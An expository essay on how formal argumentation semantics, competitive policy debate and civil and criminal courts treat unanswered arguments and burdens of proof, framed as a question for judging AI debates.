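# Burden of Proof and Unanswered Arguments in the Formal Judging of Debates

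## How an unanswered argument wins

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that a judge who could not settle the question alone can still tell which side made the better case. Every debate has to end. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) learn at the start that they have three rounds and a word limit, that they may not concede, and that a judge will decide at the end. The judge can be a person, another model, or a formal procedure that identifies which arguments in the transcript attack which others and computes which ones survive.

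Anyone judging a finite transcript has to decide how to treat arguments that got no reply. Courts have explicit rules for this. Lawyers distinguish several kinds of burden of proof, and much of the concept concerns who loses when a point goes unsupported or unanswered. Formal procedures also have a rule, which is to accept any argument that nothing attacks. This rule is easy to miss because it follows from a definition.

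### The argument graph

The standard theory goes back to Dung (1995), who set out in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* to give a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) quote the saying in *Tenability and Weak Semantics* to explain their own debate game, in which the player who makes the last move wins.

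Dung's basic object is an argument graph: a set of arguments, together with a relation that says which argument attacks which. On paper it is a set of dots with arrows between them. The content of the arguments plays no part once the graph is there, so a careful rebuttal and a feeble one each amount to a dot with an arrow coming out of it. (Numerical semantics, which give arguments degrees of strength, relax this.) To say which dots a reasonable judge may accept together, Dung needs a few definitions:

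- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

For a set of arguments S, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. To find it in a finite graph, one starts from the empty set, E₀ = ∅, and computes Eₖ₊₁ = F(Eₖ) until no new arguments appear. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the same iteration in methods for making decisions with large language models, so the 1995 definition is still in use.

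A version with labels is easier to run by hand. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, gives it roughly as follows:

1. Label IN every argument whose attackers are all OUT.
2. Label OUT every argument that has at least one attacker labelled IN.
3. Repeat both steps until a full pass adds no label.
4. Call whatever remains undecided.

At the start no argument has a label, but an argument without attackers still passes the test in step 1, because "all its attackers are OUT" is true when it has none. The iteration with F gives the same result. The empty set attacks nothing, so the arguments it defends, F(∅), are exactly those without attackers. Later rounds never remove them, since a larger set defends everything that a smaller one did.

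All the usual semantics require a judge to accept an unattacked argument. Grounded semantics is the most cautious of them, and less cautious ones, such as preferred and stable semantics, also label every unattacked argument IN. As Caminada notes, a judge cannot abstain on an argument that has no attackers. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin show in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* that a judge who only has to justify the labels IN and OUT may leave an unattacked argument undecided. They find that excessively cautious, and the standard semantics rule it out by requiring a reason for abstaining too. Accepting the unattacked argument is therefore a design choice, though a natural one.

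Under grounded semantics, every accepted argument depends on a defence that ends in some unattacked argument, and Baroni and colleagues call such a defence "rooted" in that argument. If a graph has no unattacked arguments, the grounded extension is empty. A mistake about which arguments lack an answer can therefore affect every argument whose defence depends on them.

### A chain of five moves

The simplest case is a debate in which each argument attacks the one before it. Caminada gives an example with three arguments. The first is that Ralph is going fishing because it is Sunday. The second is that he is not, because this Sunday is Mother's Day and he will be visiting his parents. The third is that he cannot visit them, because it is the spring of a leap year, when they are always away on holiday. We could add a fourth, that the parents called off this year's trip, and a fifth, that they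 then booked it again.

The proponent is the side that says Ralph is fishing, and the opponent is the other side. The procedure labels the last argument IN, because nothing attacks it, and then works back towards the first.

| Moves made | Last speaker | Labels, from the first argument to the last | Is Ralph going fishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | IN | Accepted |
| 2 | Opponent | OUT, IN | Rejected |
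| 3 | Proponent | IN, OUT, IN | Accepted |
| 4 | Opponent | OUT, IN, OUT, IN | Rejected |
| 5 | Proponent | IN, OUT, IN, OUT, IN | Accepted |

Each added turn reverses the verdict. In a chain of *n* moves, argument *k* is IN exactly when *n* − *k* is even, so the first argument is IN exactly when *n* is odd, meaning the proponent spoke last. If the proponent goes first, each side gets three turns, and both sides always attack the latest argument, the opponent makes the sixth and last move and wins whatever the topic.

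Real debates branch, which weakens this effect. If the opponent has raised two separate objections to the fishing trip, answering one of them leaves the first argument OUT. A late move changes the verdict only if it affects an argument the verdict depends on, but one such move is enough. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor (2009) draw a branching dispute that the opponent is winning, then add a single argument against one of the opponent's unanswered points, which changes the proponent's opening claim from OUT to IN.

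### The argument game

The grounded labelling can also be expressed as a game, which makes it easier to see which side carries the burden. Prakken and Sartor's version uses two strengths of attack. One argument *defeats* another if the two conflict and there is no sufficient reason to prefer the one under attack. It *strictly defeats* the other if there is also sufficient reason to prefer the attacker, so the other does not defeat it in return.

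The proponent opens with the argument at issue, and the opponent may reply with any defeater. The proponent must answer each defeater with a strict defeater, which the opponent may try to defeat in turn, and so on down every line of the exchange. A side that cannot move loses that line. The opening argument is justified if the proponent has a strategy that wins every line.

The proponent faces stricter demands than the opponent because the proponent is trying to establish a claim. The opponent only has to prevent that, and a conflict between equally strong arguments is enough. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada says that the proponent has the burden of proof and the opponent merely has to cast sufficient doubt.

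Winning one run of the game does not prove that an argument is justified. In an example from Caminada, an argument F has two attackers, A and B. A also attacks B, and nothing attacks A. If the opponent objects with B, the proponent replies with A and wins. If the opponent objects with A, the proponent has no reply. F is not in the grounded extension, but a careless opponent can still lose to it. Showing that an argument is justified takes a *winning strategy*, a tree that contains every possible objection at each of the opponent's turns and one good reply to each.

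A debate transcript looks more like a single run than like such a tree, because it holds only the objections that this opponent happened to raise. A judge who draws only the attacks the debaters made would accept F. Printing the whole tree would not help much, because the tree can grow quickly. In one family of graphs that Caminada describes, the number of branches doubles with every four arguments added.

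Caminada also describes a more compact game in which an opponent who has no counterargument must explicitly concede. The proponent says that an argument has to be the case. The opponent can say that some attacker might be the case, and must later retract that attacker or concede the argument as the exchange requires. In the fishing example, the proponent claims that Ralph is fishing, the opponent suggests that Mother's Day might prevent it, and the proponent brings up the parents' holiday. Nothing in the three-argument graph attacks the holiday, so the opponent's only legal move is to concede it. The opponent then has to retract Mother's Day and concede the fishing.

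### Three reasons for a missing reply

That obligation is reasonable when both players must argue from a fixed set of statements, as they do in the game but not in most debates. In Prakken and Sartor's game, neither player may add to the set, so running out of moves means that it holds no further counterargument. They point out that legal procedure is different. Much of this theory was developed for a similar setting, in which a program generates arguments from a database and then evaluates them. If the program generates every argument the database supports and none of them attacks a given argument, then the database supports no attack on it.

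Debaters supply the arguments in a debate, and a reply can be missing for at least three reasons. In the fishing debate, for example, the claim about the parents' holiday is still unanswered after the third move.

An argument may go unanswered because no reply exists. If a debater claims that the parents are on holiday, and there is nothing sensible to say against it, the other side's silence is good evidence for the claim.

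*An answer exists, but the opponent did not find it.* The parents called off the trip, but the opponent does not know that or did not think to check. In this case, how much a judge can infer from the silence depends on how able the opponent is and how hard it searched.

The opponent may know about the cancelled trip but have no turn left to mention it, because the rules allowed only three moves. A word limit can have the same effect on a smaller scale, by making a debater choose which objections to answer. The silence then results from the rules of the debate and gives the judge hardly any evidence about Ralph's parents.

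In all three cases, the graph has three arguments, with one arrow from the second to the first and another from the third to the second, so the labels are also the same. This is a known limitation of the formalism. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) describes it as an assumption of complete information, under which a missing arrow between two arguments means that the attack certainly does not exist. Applied to a transcript, the assumption treats an argument as having no possible reply even if the debaters merely failed to find one or had no turn left to give one.

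One can weaken the assumption by working with *incomplete* graphs, as Mailly does, in which some arguments and attacks are marked as uncertain. Each way of settling the uncertain parts yields an ordinary graph, called a *completion*, and the judge can check whether an argument survives in some completions or in all of them. Suppose the holiday claim has one possible attacker, the cancelled trip, and the judge is unsure whether to include it. In the completion without the cancellation, the holiday claim is IN and Ralph goes fishing; in the completion with it, the holiday claim is OUT and he does not. The fishing claim is therefore possibly but not necessarily acceptable, which seems a fairer report of the state of the debate when time runs out.

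However, someone has to write down the uncertain arguments first. That may be feasible when a debater had an objection ready but no turn in which to make it, since the judge could ask for it. It is much harder when nobody thought of the objection.

### Silence and ties

A judge may also be unable to decide when both sides have spoken. The textbook case is the Nixon diamond, which has two arguments: Nixon was a Quaker, so he was a pacifist, and Nixon was a Republican, so he was not. Each argument attacks the other, and neither is stronger. The labelling procedure can't start because both arguments are attacked, so both stay undecided and the grounded extension is empty. Prakken and Sartor call such arguments *defensible*. A rational adjudicator is convinced neither that the claim is true nor that it is false.

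The bolder semantics allow the Nixon tie to be broken in either direction. Preferred semantics, for example, gives two acceptable sets, one with each argument. But the bolder semantics still require an unattacked argument to be accepted.

Dung's opening example passes through both situations in three moves. Two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the second speaker's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, so both are undecided. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument attacks the second, and nothing attacks it. It is therefore labelled IN, the second becomes OUT, and the first changes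 from undecided to IN. "If the exchange stops here", Dung writes, the first speaker has the last word. These labels do not depend on whether the accusation of terrorism is true or whether the other speaker had an answer to it.

A judge who must name a winner needs one rule for a tie and another for a chain of arguments that ends without a reply. The rule for a tie settles which side loses when the arguments balance. In the argument game, the proponent loses, because the proponent needs a strict defeater and an even conflict does not supply one. Reversing that rule would change the verdict on Nixon but not the fishing table, because no argument in the chain is ever undecided. For the chain, the judge has to decide what a missing reply means, and whether it means the same thing when the debater had no turn left to reply.

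## Dropped arguments in competitive debate

In American policy debate, a team that does not answer an argument is treated as conceding it, whatever the reason. Two teams of two students compete. The affirmative team, the proponent, proposes a plan that falls under an assigned resolution, for example that the federal government should reform some area of law. The negative team, the opponent, argues against the plan. Much of the material consists of "cards", which *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes as long quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line claim that the quotation is meant to support.

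Each team gives four speeches. The high school times below come from the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), and the college times from the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026).

| Speech | High school | College |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| First negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
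| Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |

Three minutes of cross-examination follow each constructive speech, and each team has a few minutes of preparation time to use as it likes. At the National Debate Tournament, a judge's ballot must name one side as the sole winner, and in preliminary rounds it is due 2 hours and 45 minutes after the official start. If the judge misses the deadline, a coin toss decides that judge's vote.

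Judges and debaters keep a written record called the *flow*. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a textbook published by the National Speech & Debate Association, recommends a separate sheet for each major argument, with a column for each stage of the debate. A reader can then follow an objection across the page to its answer, the answer to that answer, and so on. Each sheet is close to a hand-drawn argument graph, and an unanswered argument leaves a blank space in the next column.

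Debaters call an unanswered argument *dropped*. The association's event rules for policy debate set out the speeches and their times but don't cover dropped arguments. The convention for judging them comes from textbooks, coaching and instructions to judges. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a tournament handout, judges should treat a dropped argument as valid even if they personally disagree with it, and should do the same for arguments that got a poor response. Smelko and Smelko give a coaching estimate, not a measurement, that if the second affirmative speaker misses a complete and well-evidenced negative argument, the affirmative will or should lose 90% of the time. Courts have a similar but narrower convention, under which silence can sometimes count as an admission.

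### Three attacks, two answers

Suppose the affirmative proposes that the federal government pay for free city buses. The negative makes three objections in one speech: the buses will be too crowded, most of the new riders would otherwise have walked, and cities will cut routes once they stop collecting fares. The affirmative speaker has a good answer to each, but runs out of time before giving the third, a report showing that cities without fares kept their routes.

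The graph has six arguments: the claim that the plan is a good idea, three objections attacking it, and two answers that each attack one objection. Under grounded semantics the labels come out as follows:

1. Nothing attacks the two answers or the objection about routes, so all three are IN.
2. The objections about crowding and walking each have an attacker that is IN, so they are OUT.
3. The claim has one attacker that is IN, the objection about routes, so the claim is OUT.

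The speaker answered two of the three objections well, but the unanswered third is enough to keep the claim from being IN. With another thirty seconds, the speaker would have answered it too, making all three objections OUT and the claim IN.

The speech times make it harder for the affirmative to answer every argument. The second negative constructive and the first negative rebuttal come back to back, so a high school negative team speaks for 13 minutes before the affirmative gets 5 minutes to respond. If an objection takes *a* seconds to make and *b* seconds to answer, the negative can make up to 780/*a* objections and the affirmative can answer 300/*b*. To answer the maximum number, the affirmative needs *b*/*a* to be at most 5/13, so each answer must take less than 40% as long as the objection. The actual limit is looser, because the negative spends much of its 13 minutes defending objections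 it has already made, and one answer sometimes deals with several objections. Still, Smelko and Smelko call the first affirmative rebuttal the most difficult speech to give. They describe the negative's long block as compensation for the affirmative's advantages of choosing the plan and speaking first and last. OpenAI's researchers later worried about a similar imbalance between attack and defence in AI debates.

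*Spreading* is very rapid delivery that fits as many arguments as possible into a speech. In faster debates, listeners can barely follow the words, so teams hand each other their pages as they read. America Magazine attributes the practice to the treatment of dropped arguments, which led ambitious debaters to try to overwhelm their opponents with more points than they could answer. The magazine's essay also accuses high school debate of "enabling, at times even creating, our divisive culture", a much bigger claim that is harder to establish.

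*Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* (Jacobs, 2020) quotes a defender of spreading, Mark Arnold, who directed the team that won the 1974 national tournament. Arnold considered debate an intellectual game in which speech was merely a convenience, so he thought complaints about delivery were irrelevant. On that view, speed does no harm as long as both teams and the judge can keep up. But it doesn't remove the imbalance, because if both teams double their speed, *a* and *b* both halve and their ratio stays the same.

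A conceded argument does not always decide a debate. In the graph, any surviving objection defeats the claim, but a debate judge can accept that cities would cut a few routes and still think the plan worthwhile. In Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2009*, one judge of the 2009 college final noted that the affirmative had conceded an argument about war, then asked, "but what did they concede?" and did not think it amounted to much. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs*, written for a Christian debate league, advises that dropping a lesser argument does not necessarily lose the debate when a more important one outweighs it. The plain graph cannot represent this because it has no measure of how much each objection matters. The three-attack example therefore applies most directly when each objection alone would be enough to defeat the plan.

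### Late arguments and abandoned ones

In a simple chain of replies, whoever speaks last wins. The affirmative speaks last in policy debate, so without another rule it could hold back its best arguments until the negative had no turns left.

Leagues deal with this by restricting what a late speech can add. The *Team Policy Debate Rules* of Stoa, another Christian league, allow rebuttals to add new evidence, examples and analysis for existing lines of argument, but prohibit new lines and tell judges to disregard them. NCFCA's *Choosing a Winner* (2025) gives the same instruction, explaining that the other team has no adequate opportunity to respond. By custom, judges are stricter about the final speech. According to Smelko and Smelko, most let the last affirmative speaker develop answers from the previous affirmative speech, but few accept wholly new ones.

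This sensible restriction takes away most of the advantage of the last word, but it also stops a side from repairing earlier omissions. In the bus example, suppose the affirmative ran out of time in its first rebuttal. It speaks for another five minutes at the end of the debate and could easily read out the report on bus routes then, but most judges would ignore the new evidence. A side has to introduce its answer by the last speech in which new answers are allowed, and for the affirmative that is usually the speech with the most ground to cover.

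Another rule requires a team to extend the arguments it makes, which means carrying them into later speeches and developing them in light of the replies. Jacobs lists *extension* among the six obligations of reasonable debate, along with duties such as rebuttal and meeting the burden of proof. A team that wants to benefit from a dropped argument has to point out the omission and explain why it matters. Grounded semantics has no such requirement, since an unattacked argument stays IN whether or not anyone mentions it again.

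Having to extend arguments limits how much a team can gain by making many of them. Smelko and Smelko note that the last negative speaker usually concentrates on one or perhaps two positions. A negative team that opened with ten weak objections must eventually choose among them and defend its choice. But by then the affirmative has spent time on all ten, and the negative can choose the one that got the weakest answer.

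A team can also lose ground by abandoning its own argument. In an example from the textbook, the negative argues that the plan would reduce the president's political support and so defeat a trade agreement that keeps peace in Korea. The affirmative replies that the plan would increase that support, making the agreement more likely to pass. The negative then drops the subject without answering. The affirmative can now combine its unanswered reply with the negative's own premises to claim peace in Korea as an extra benefit of its plan.

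Smelko and Smelko also tell debaters not to ask during cross-examination whether the other side has dropped an argument, because the question gives that side a chance to repair the mistake. This is good advice for winning, but it gives the team best placed to find out whether an answer exists a reason not to ask. The proponent in Caminada's discussion game has no such reason, because concessions are compulsory.

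### Presumption and the status quo

When both sides have answered every argument and the case still looks even, policy debate traditionally relies on *presumption*, which favours the status quo and therefore the negative. The encyclopedia article *Policy debate* gives a strong version of this rule, in which the negative wins automatically unless the affirmative proves that its plan is better than the status quo.

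The idea of presumption owes its usual form to the English churchman and logician Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). Whately wrote that a presumption in favour of something is "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof lies on whoever disputes it. Whately denied that presumption has anything to do with probability. The law's presumption that a prisoner is innocent requires the accusers to make their case, but it does not imply that most prisoners are innocent. Similarly, a negative team that wins on presumption has not shown that the plan is bad.

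Whately argued that existing institutions have a presumption in their favor because change "is not a good in itself", so anyone who wants a change should give a reason for it. He added that the critic ought to show that a change for the better is possible, not just point to some inconvenience in the present arrangement. Likewise, the affirmative's opening speech normally has to establish a significant problem, show that the present system cannot solve it, and show that the plan can.

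According to Jacobs, the debate theorist James O'Neill first set out these concepts clearly for debaters in a 1917 textbook, drawing on legal studies. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports that Hahn and Oaksford blame Whately for a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to ordinary argument, but argues that the two settings share a structure. In its main example, from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, A wants M to invest in A's property and B opposes it. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money and B gets what B wanted without proving anything. A debate about whether to adopt a plan resembles this, since a judge who remains unconvinced has no reason to adopt it. The analogy is weaker for a question of fact, where neither answer amounts to leaving things as they are.

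Whately also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who proposes to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, which shifts the burden to the restriction's defenders. So debaters may have to argue about which side loses a tie. Not all leagues tell judges to default to the status quo. When everything seems equal, NCFCA advises judges to decide which arguments deserve the most weight.

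Presumption would not affect the bus debate, which, like the fishing chain, leaves no argument undecided.

### How strictly to follow the record

Judges disagree about whether to accept a dropped argument that they think is bad. Under the stricter approach, which debaters call "tech over truth," the judge decides from the flow, even if that means voting for a claim the judge doesn't believe.

The case for this strict approach rests largely on fairness. Tournaments assign the sides, so a student may have to defend a position that the judge dislikes. If judges correct errors that the other team missed, they will probably notice errors they disagree with more readily than errors they share. The *General Debate Judge Guide* accordingly leaves it to the opposing team to point out mistakes. The strict approach also gives teams a reason to listen and respond, since they can't count on the judge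 to deal with weak arguments. It also lets the debate end, because a judge who may add arguments has no obvious place to stop, and the losing team can always complain that the judge overlooked an argument in its favour.

In the 2011 college final, a judge found for the negative on an argument about global warming and did not count a reply that the judge had thought of but the affirmative had not made. The judge's ballot, in Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2011*, includes the remark that if the affirmative had argued that warming would not kill everyone, "it would have changed the debate significantly for me." The prompt for AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) similarly requires the judge to note dropped arguments and not to introduce arguments of its own.

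In the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, the debate coach Bryce Piotrowski attacks the strict approach. The piece concerns Public Forum, a different format with shorter speeches. Suppose a team asserts, with no evidence, that data centres use so much water that they will cause human extinction, and the other team never responds but is otherwise ahead. A judge who votes for the other team has already intervened. For judges who would accept the argument, Piotrowski shortens it step by step until only "data centers" and "extinction" remain, with an arrow between them. At some point every reasonable judge refuses to call it an argument, so the disagreement is about where to draw the line.

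Piotrowski argues that debaters have no duty to answer an argument until it is complete. A judge should be able to explain its claim, reasons and importance back to the debaters without adding any reasoning of the judge's own. The aim is educational. Debaters do whatever wins, so judges who reward incomplete arguments will hear more of them. *Tech and Truth*, by the coaching company DebateDrills, similarly objects to judges who vote for a conceded claim that came with no reason. One judge in *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements about how they decide, warns that a minimally developed argument may not be persuasive "even if it is dropped".

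The completeness test seems right to me as far as it goes, but it is not a test of truth.

 

Piotrowski makes clear that the worry about such arguments is not that they are false. A false argument with a clear claim, a reason and some evidence passes the test, and it stands if the other side drops it. The test determines which arguments enter the graph but does not change how they are labelled.

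That helps against spreading, because a team that must develop every objection properly has time for fewer. It does not help the bus plan if the negative explained its objection about routes and supported it with evidence. Piotrowski also says that judges should not imagine arguments that nobody made, so the unread report would still not count. To reach the other verdict, a judge would have to ask whether the affirmative had an answer but ran out of time to give it, and the flow cannot show this because it is blank either way.

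## Silence and the burden of proof in court

Silence is less ambiguous in civil court than on the flow because the court process fixes, before trial, which statements a party has to answer. A lawsuit opens with pleadings, documents in which the plaintiff makes allegations and the defendant responds.

In US federal courts, the effect of silence in the pleadings depends on whether the rules required a reply. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 8(b)(6), an allegation that the other party does not deny counts as admitted if a reply was required and as denied if it was not. Suppose a seller sues a buyer and alleges that she accepted his offer of a used van. She has to answer, so if she does not address that allegation, she admits it. If she then raises a new point and the rules require no further reply, the seller concedes nothing by staying silent. In an argument graph, both statements would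 be IN because nothing attacks either of them.

Courts also have to decide what counts as a denial. Some defendants write that they neither admit nor deny an allegation. The State Bar of Michigan explains that under the state's rules this counts as an admission because it is not an explicit denial. In *Pitcher v Pitcher*, the Michigan Supreme Court held that such an answer was in practice an admission because the defendant must have had personal knowledge of the matters in question.

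For that reason, a judge can infer less from the silence of someone who could not know the answer than from that of someone who knows it and withholds it.

Dutch courts follow a similar rule. Under the version in the official gazette, Staatsblad (1988), the judge must treat a fact as established if one party states it and the other does not adequately dispute it. The judge may still demand proof if accepting the fact would produce a legal result that the parties are not free to settle between themselves. Article 149 of the Dutch code now governs this, and an act in Staatsblad (2024) requires the summons to tell defendants what happens if they do not dispute the facts it states.

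Italian law treats silence as a concession only if the party has appeared in the case. Article 115 of the code of civil procedure, which the Turin judge Tassone quotes in *Il principio di non contestazione*, obliges judges to rely on facts that such a party does not specifically contest. Before an amendment put this principle into article 115, one scholar called it tacit and uncertain in its foundation, as Frus recalls in *Principio di non contestazione*. Under the article, a defendant who answers everything except one point can lose that point. If the defendant never appears, the claimant must still prove the facts behind the claim, as Russo (2015) notes in *Brevi osservazioni sull'onere di specifica contestazione e il divieto di nova*. One possible reason is that a gap in a detailed response is better evidence of agreement than a failure to appear.

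### Premises beyond attack

Prakken and Sartor call the duty behind these rules the *burden of contesting*. Besides ordinary premises, their logic has assumptions, which a reasoner gives up as soon as there is evidence against them. To model the burden of contesting, they add a third kind of premise, which they call "certain". If a party had to contest a statement and did not, the statement enters the final stage as a "certain" premise and no counterargument can attack it, even if the side that made it offered no evidence.

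Admission by silence is more binding than acceptance under grounded semantics, where an unattacked argument is IN only until someone adds an attacker. If the buyer admits by silence that she accepted the offer, later testimony that she refused it makes no difference.

The admission also covers only the statement itself, not every conclusion the other side wants to draw from it. The buyer can still argue that she was insane when she accepted. The debate judge who asked what a team had actually conceded was making a similar distinction.

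Silence can also harm a party that would benefit from a statement. Under a *burden of claiming*, the court cannot accept the statement unless that party has claimed it. In Dutch civil procedure, the plaintiff must claim the facts underlying the case at the first possible stage, and the defendant must do the same for any exception. Prakken and Sartor model this burden by disregarding, at the end, every argument for a conclusion that the interested party did not claim in time.

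A statement carries a *burden of argument* if the court cannot accept it without some argument for it. In the model, such a statement cannot be used as a premise, so a party who needs it has to derive it from something else. Debate judges apply much the same test when they refuse to vote for a dropped claim that its speaker gave no reason for.

### A murder trial, stage by stage

Once the parties do contest an issue, two further burdens matter. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on the issue. That evidence need only be strong enough that reasonable people could disagree about the issue. In common-law systems the judge checks this, and a party who falls short loses the issue without the jury considering it. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince whoever decides the facts, to the required degree, once all the evidence is in. Wigmore's name for it, the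 risk of non-persuasion, is apt because the burden matters only if the jury remains in doubt.

The law imposes both of these burdens but not the *tactical burden*, which a party has whenever it would probably lose if no more evidence came in.

Prakken and Sartor formalize this by treating a trial as a series of stages, each with its own pool of claims and premises. The argument game is played at each stage with the contents of that pool. The game's result at the final stage shows whether a party has met the burden of persuasion. The result at an earlier stage shows who has the tactical burden, although the parties have to guess which arguments the court will find stronger.

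The main example is a murder trial. Killing with intent is murder, unless an exception such as self-defence applies. The prosecution has the burdens of production and persuasion for the killing and the intent. For self-defence, the defence has the burden of production, since the prosecution cannot be expected to rebut every conceivable excuse in advance. Once the defence has produced some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution must persuade the court that there was none.

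| After this stage | Burden of production | Burden of persuasion | Tactical burden | Verdict if the trial stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge, with no evidence yet | Prosecution, on killing and intent | Prosecution | Prosecution | Not guilty |
| Killing and intent proved | Defence, on self-defence | Prosecution | Defence | Guilty |
| A witness reports a knife | Met by both sides | Prosecution, now also against self-defence | Prosecution | Not guilty |
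| A witness reports time to run away | Met by both sides | Prosecution | Defence | Guilty |
| The second witness proves to be the victim's friend | Met by both sides | Prosecution | Prosecution | Not guilty |

The guilty verdict in the second row depends partly on silence. The argument for murder assumes that no exception, such as self-defence, applies, and nobody has yet mentioned one. The prosecution therefore wins on self-defence without offering any evidence about it.

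The defence then calls a witness who says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The defence infers from the knife that the accused's life was threatened, and from that threat that the accused acted in self-defence. The judge must first decide whether this evidence is enough to raise the issue of self-defence. If the judge rules that it is not, the ruling enters the graph as a strict defeater of the defence's argument, and the procedure allows no reply to it. The accused then loses on self-defence, whatever doubts the jury might have had. The table assumes that the judge finds the evidence sufficient.

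The prosecution answers with a second witness, who says the accused had time to run away. This testimony attacks a middle step of the defence's argument, the claim of a threat to life. It restores the guilty verdict only if the court finds it stronger than the knife testimony by the margin the proof standard requires. If the two witnesses seem equally credible, each argument defeats the other, self-defence remains undecided, and the accused goes free.

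Finally, the defence shows that the second witness was a friend of the victim. This attacks the inference from what the witness said to what happened, which logicians call *undercutting*, without proving that the accused had no time to run. The second witness's testimony is now OUT, so the knife argument is IN again.

From the second row onwards, each argument in the trial attacks the one before. The verdict alternates as it did for Ralph's fishing trip, even though the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion throughout. If the evidence had closed before the defence learned of the friendship, the model's verdict would have been guilty. A tactical burden means that the defence needs another argument, but whether it has time to find one depends on the rules of procedure, whose details Prakken and Sartor leave out.

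Prakken and Sartor, following the legal scholar C. R. Williams, think that lawyers who say the burden of production shifts back and forth during a trial are confusing it with the tactical burden. A party who has met the burden of production is finished with it, and only the tactical burden can shift any number of times.

### The same graph with the opposite verdict

In civil cases, the party who relies on a legal exception usually has to prove it. Under Dutch and Italian law, an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless the person accepting was insane at the time. The plaintiff has the burdens of production and persuasion for the offer and acceptance, and the defendant has both burdens for the insanity exception.

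Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, suppose that the defendant produces a written medical statement to show that she was insane. The plaintiff responds with evidence that the statement may not be authentic, and the court cannot decide whether it is. The defendant has met her burden of production but has not persuaded the court that she was insane, so the plaintiff wins.

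The standard argument game gives the opposite result. The contract is the claim at issue, so the plaintiff is the proponent and must strictly defeat the argument from insanity. Evidence that leaves the court in doubt cannot do that, so the claim fails.

Comparing this with the murder trial shows why no adjustment to the labelling alone will help. Take the version of the trial in which the two witnesses are equally credible:

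| | Murder trial | Contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Killing with intent, so murder | Offer and acceptance, so a contract |
| Argument that defeats it | Knife, so self-defence | Medical statement, so insanity |
| Argument in an even conflict with the second | Time to run away, so no threat to life | Statement not authentic |
| Labels under grounded semantics | All undecided | All undecided |
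| Who should win | The accused, who resists the main claim | The plaintiff, who makes the main claim |

The arrows are the same in both columns, so any procedure that uses only the arrows must treat the two cases alike, but the law treats them differently.

The rule for ties has to vary from issue to issue within a single case. In a contract case, for example, the plaintiff should not win every tie. He has to prove acceptance, so he should lose if the evidence on it is evenly balanced.

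The burden can even vary between two objections by the same defendant. Suppose two witnesses testify that she accepted the offer, and she attacks their credibility. The plaintiff relies on the commonsense generalisation that two witnesses who agree are usually telling the truth. She has only a tactical burden, and reasonable doubt about the witnesses may be enough to defeat his proof of acceptance. If she had pleaded insanity instead, raising doubt about her sanity would not have been enough.

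### Swapping roles

In 2001 Prakken changed the argument game to allow for this. The new version also takes as input two lists, one for each party, of the statements on which that party has the burden of persuasion. The lists may not overlap or contradict each other. The plaintiff and defendant stay the same, but either can be the proponent on one issue and the opponent on another. Prakken and Sartor explain that the roles reverse whenever the current opponent argues for a statement on their own list.

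The contract case then runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff, as proponent, argues that the offer and acceptance made a contract.
2. The defendant replies that the medical statement shows she was insane. Insanity is on her list, so she becomes the proponent and her argument must strictly defeat his. It does, because his argument merely assumed that no exception applied.
3. The plaintiff, now the opponent, argues that the statement is not authentic. The evidence is balanced, so his argument defeats hers without strictly defeating it. For an opponent that is enough.
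4. The defendant needs a strict defeater and has none. She has run out of moves, and the contract stands.

In the murder trial self-defence is not on the accused's list, so the roles never reverse and an even balance still leads to acquittal.

The extra lists have a theoretical drawback, which is that the role-swapping game has no counterpart to Dung's definitions of acceptable sets of arguments. Prakken and Sartor acknowledge that this raises questions about whether mainstream logics of this kind are adequate for legal reasoning. In practice, running a transcript through an ordinary grounded solver means choosing a single allocation of the burden for every issue in it.

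Swapping roles changes who loses a tie, but not what happens to an unanswered argument. If the plaintiff never questions the medical statement, nothing attacks the argument from insanity, and the defendant wins even though she had the burden of persuasion.

### Arguing about the burden itself

Parties also argue about who has to prove what, sometimes because they read a rule differently. One lawyer might read the law of contract as "offer and acceptance, unless the buyer was insane", and another as "offer and acceptance by a sane buyer". Both versions describe the same valid contracts, but the second makes sanity part of what the plaintiff has to show. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, observe that disputes about the burden are often implicitly disputes about the precise form of a rule. They extend a dialogue game so that the parties can argue over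 whether the burden has shifted. A party whose claim is challenged can challenge the challenge, which opens a separate discussion about which side must give an argument.

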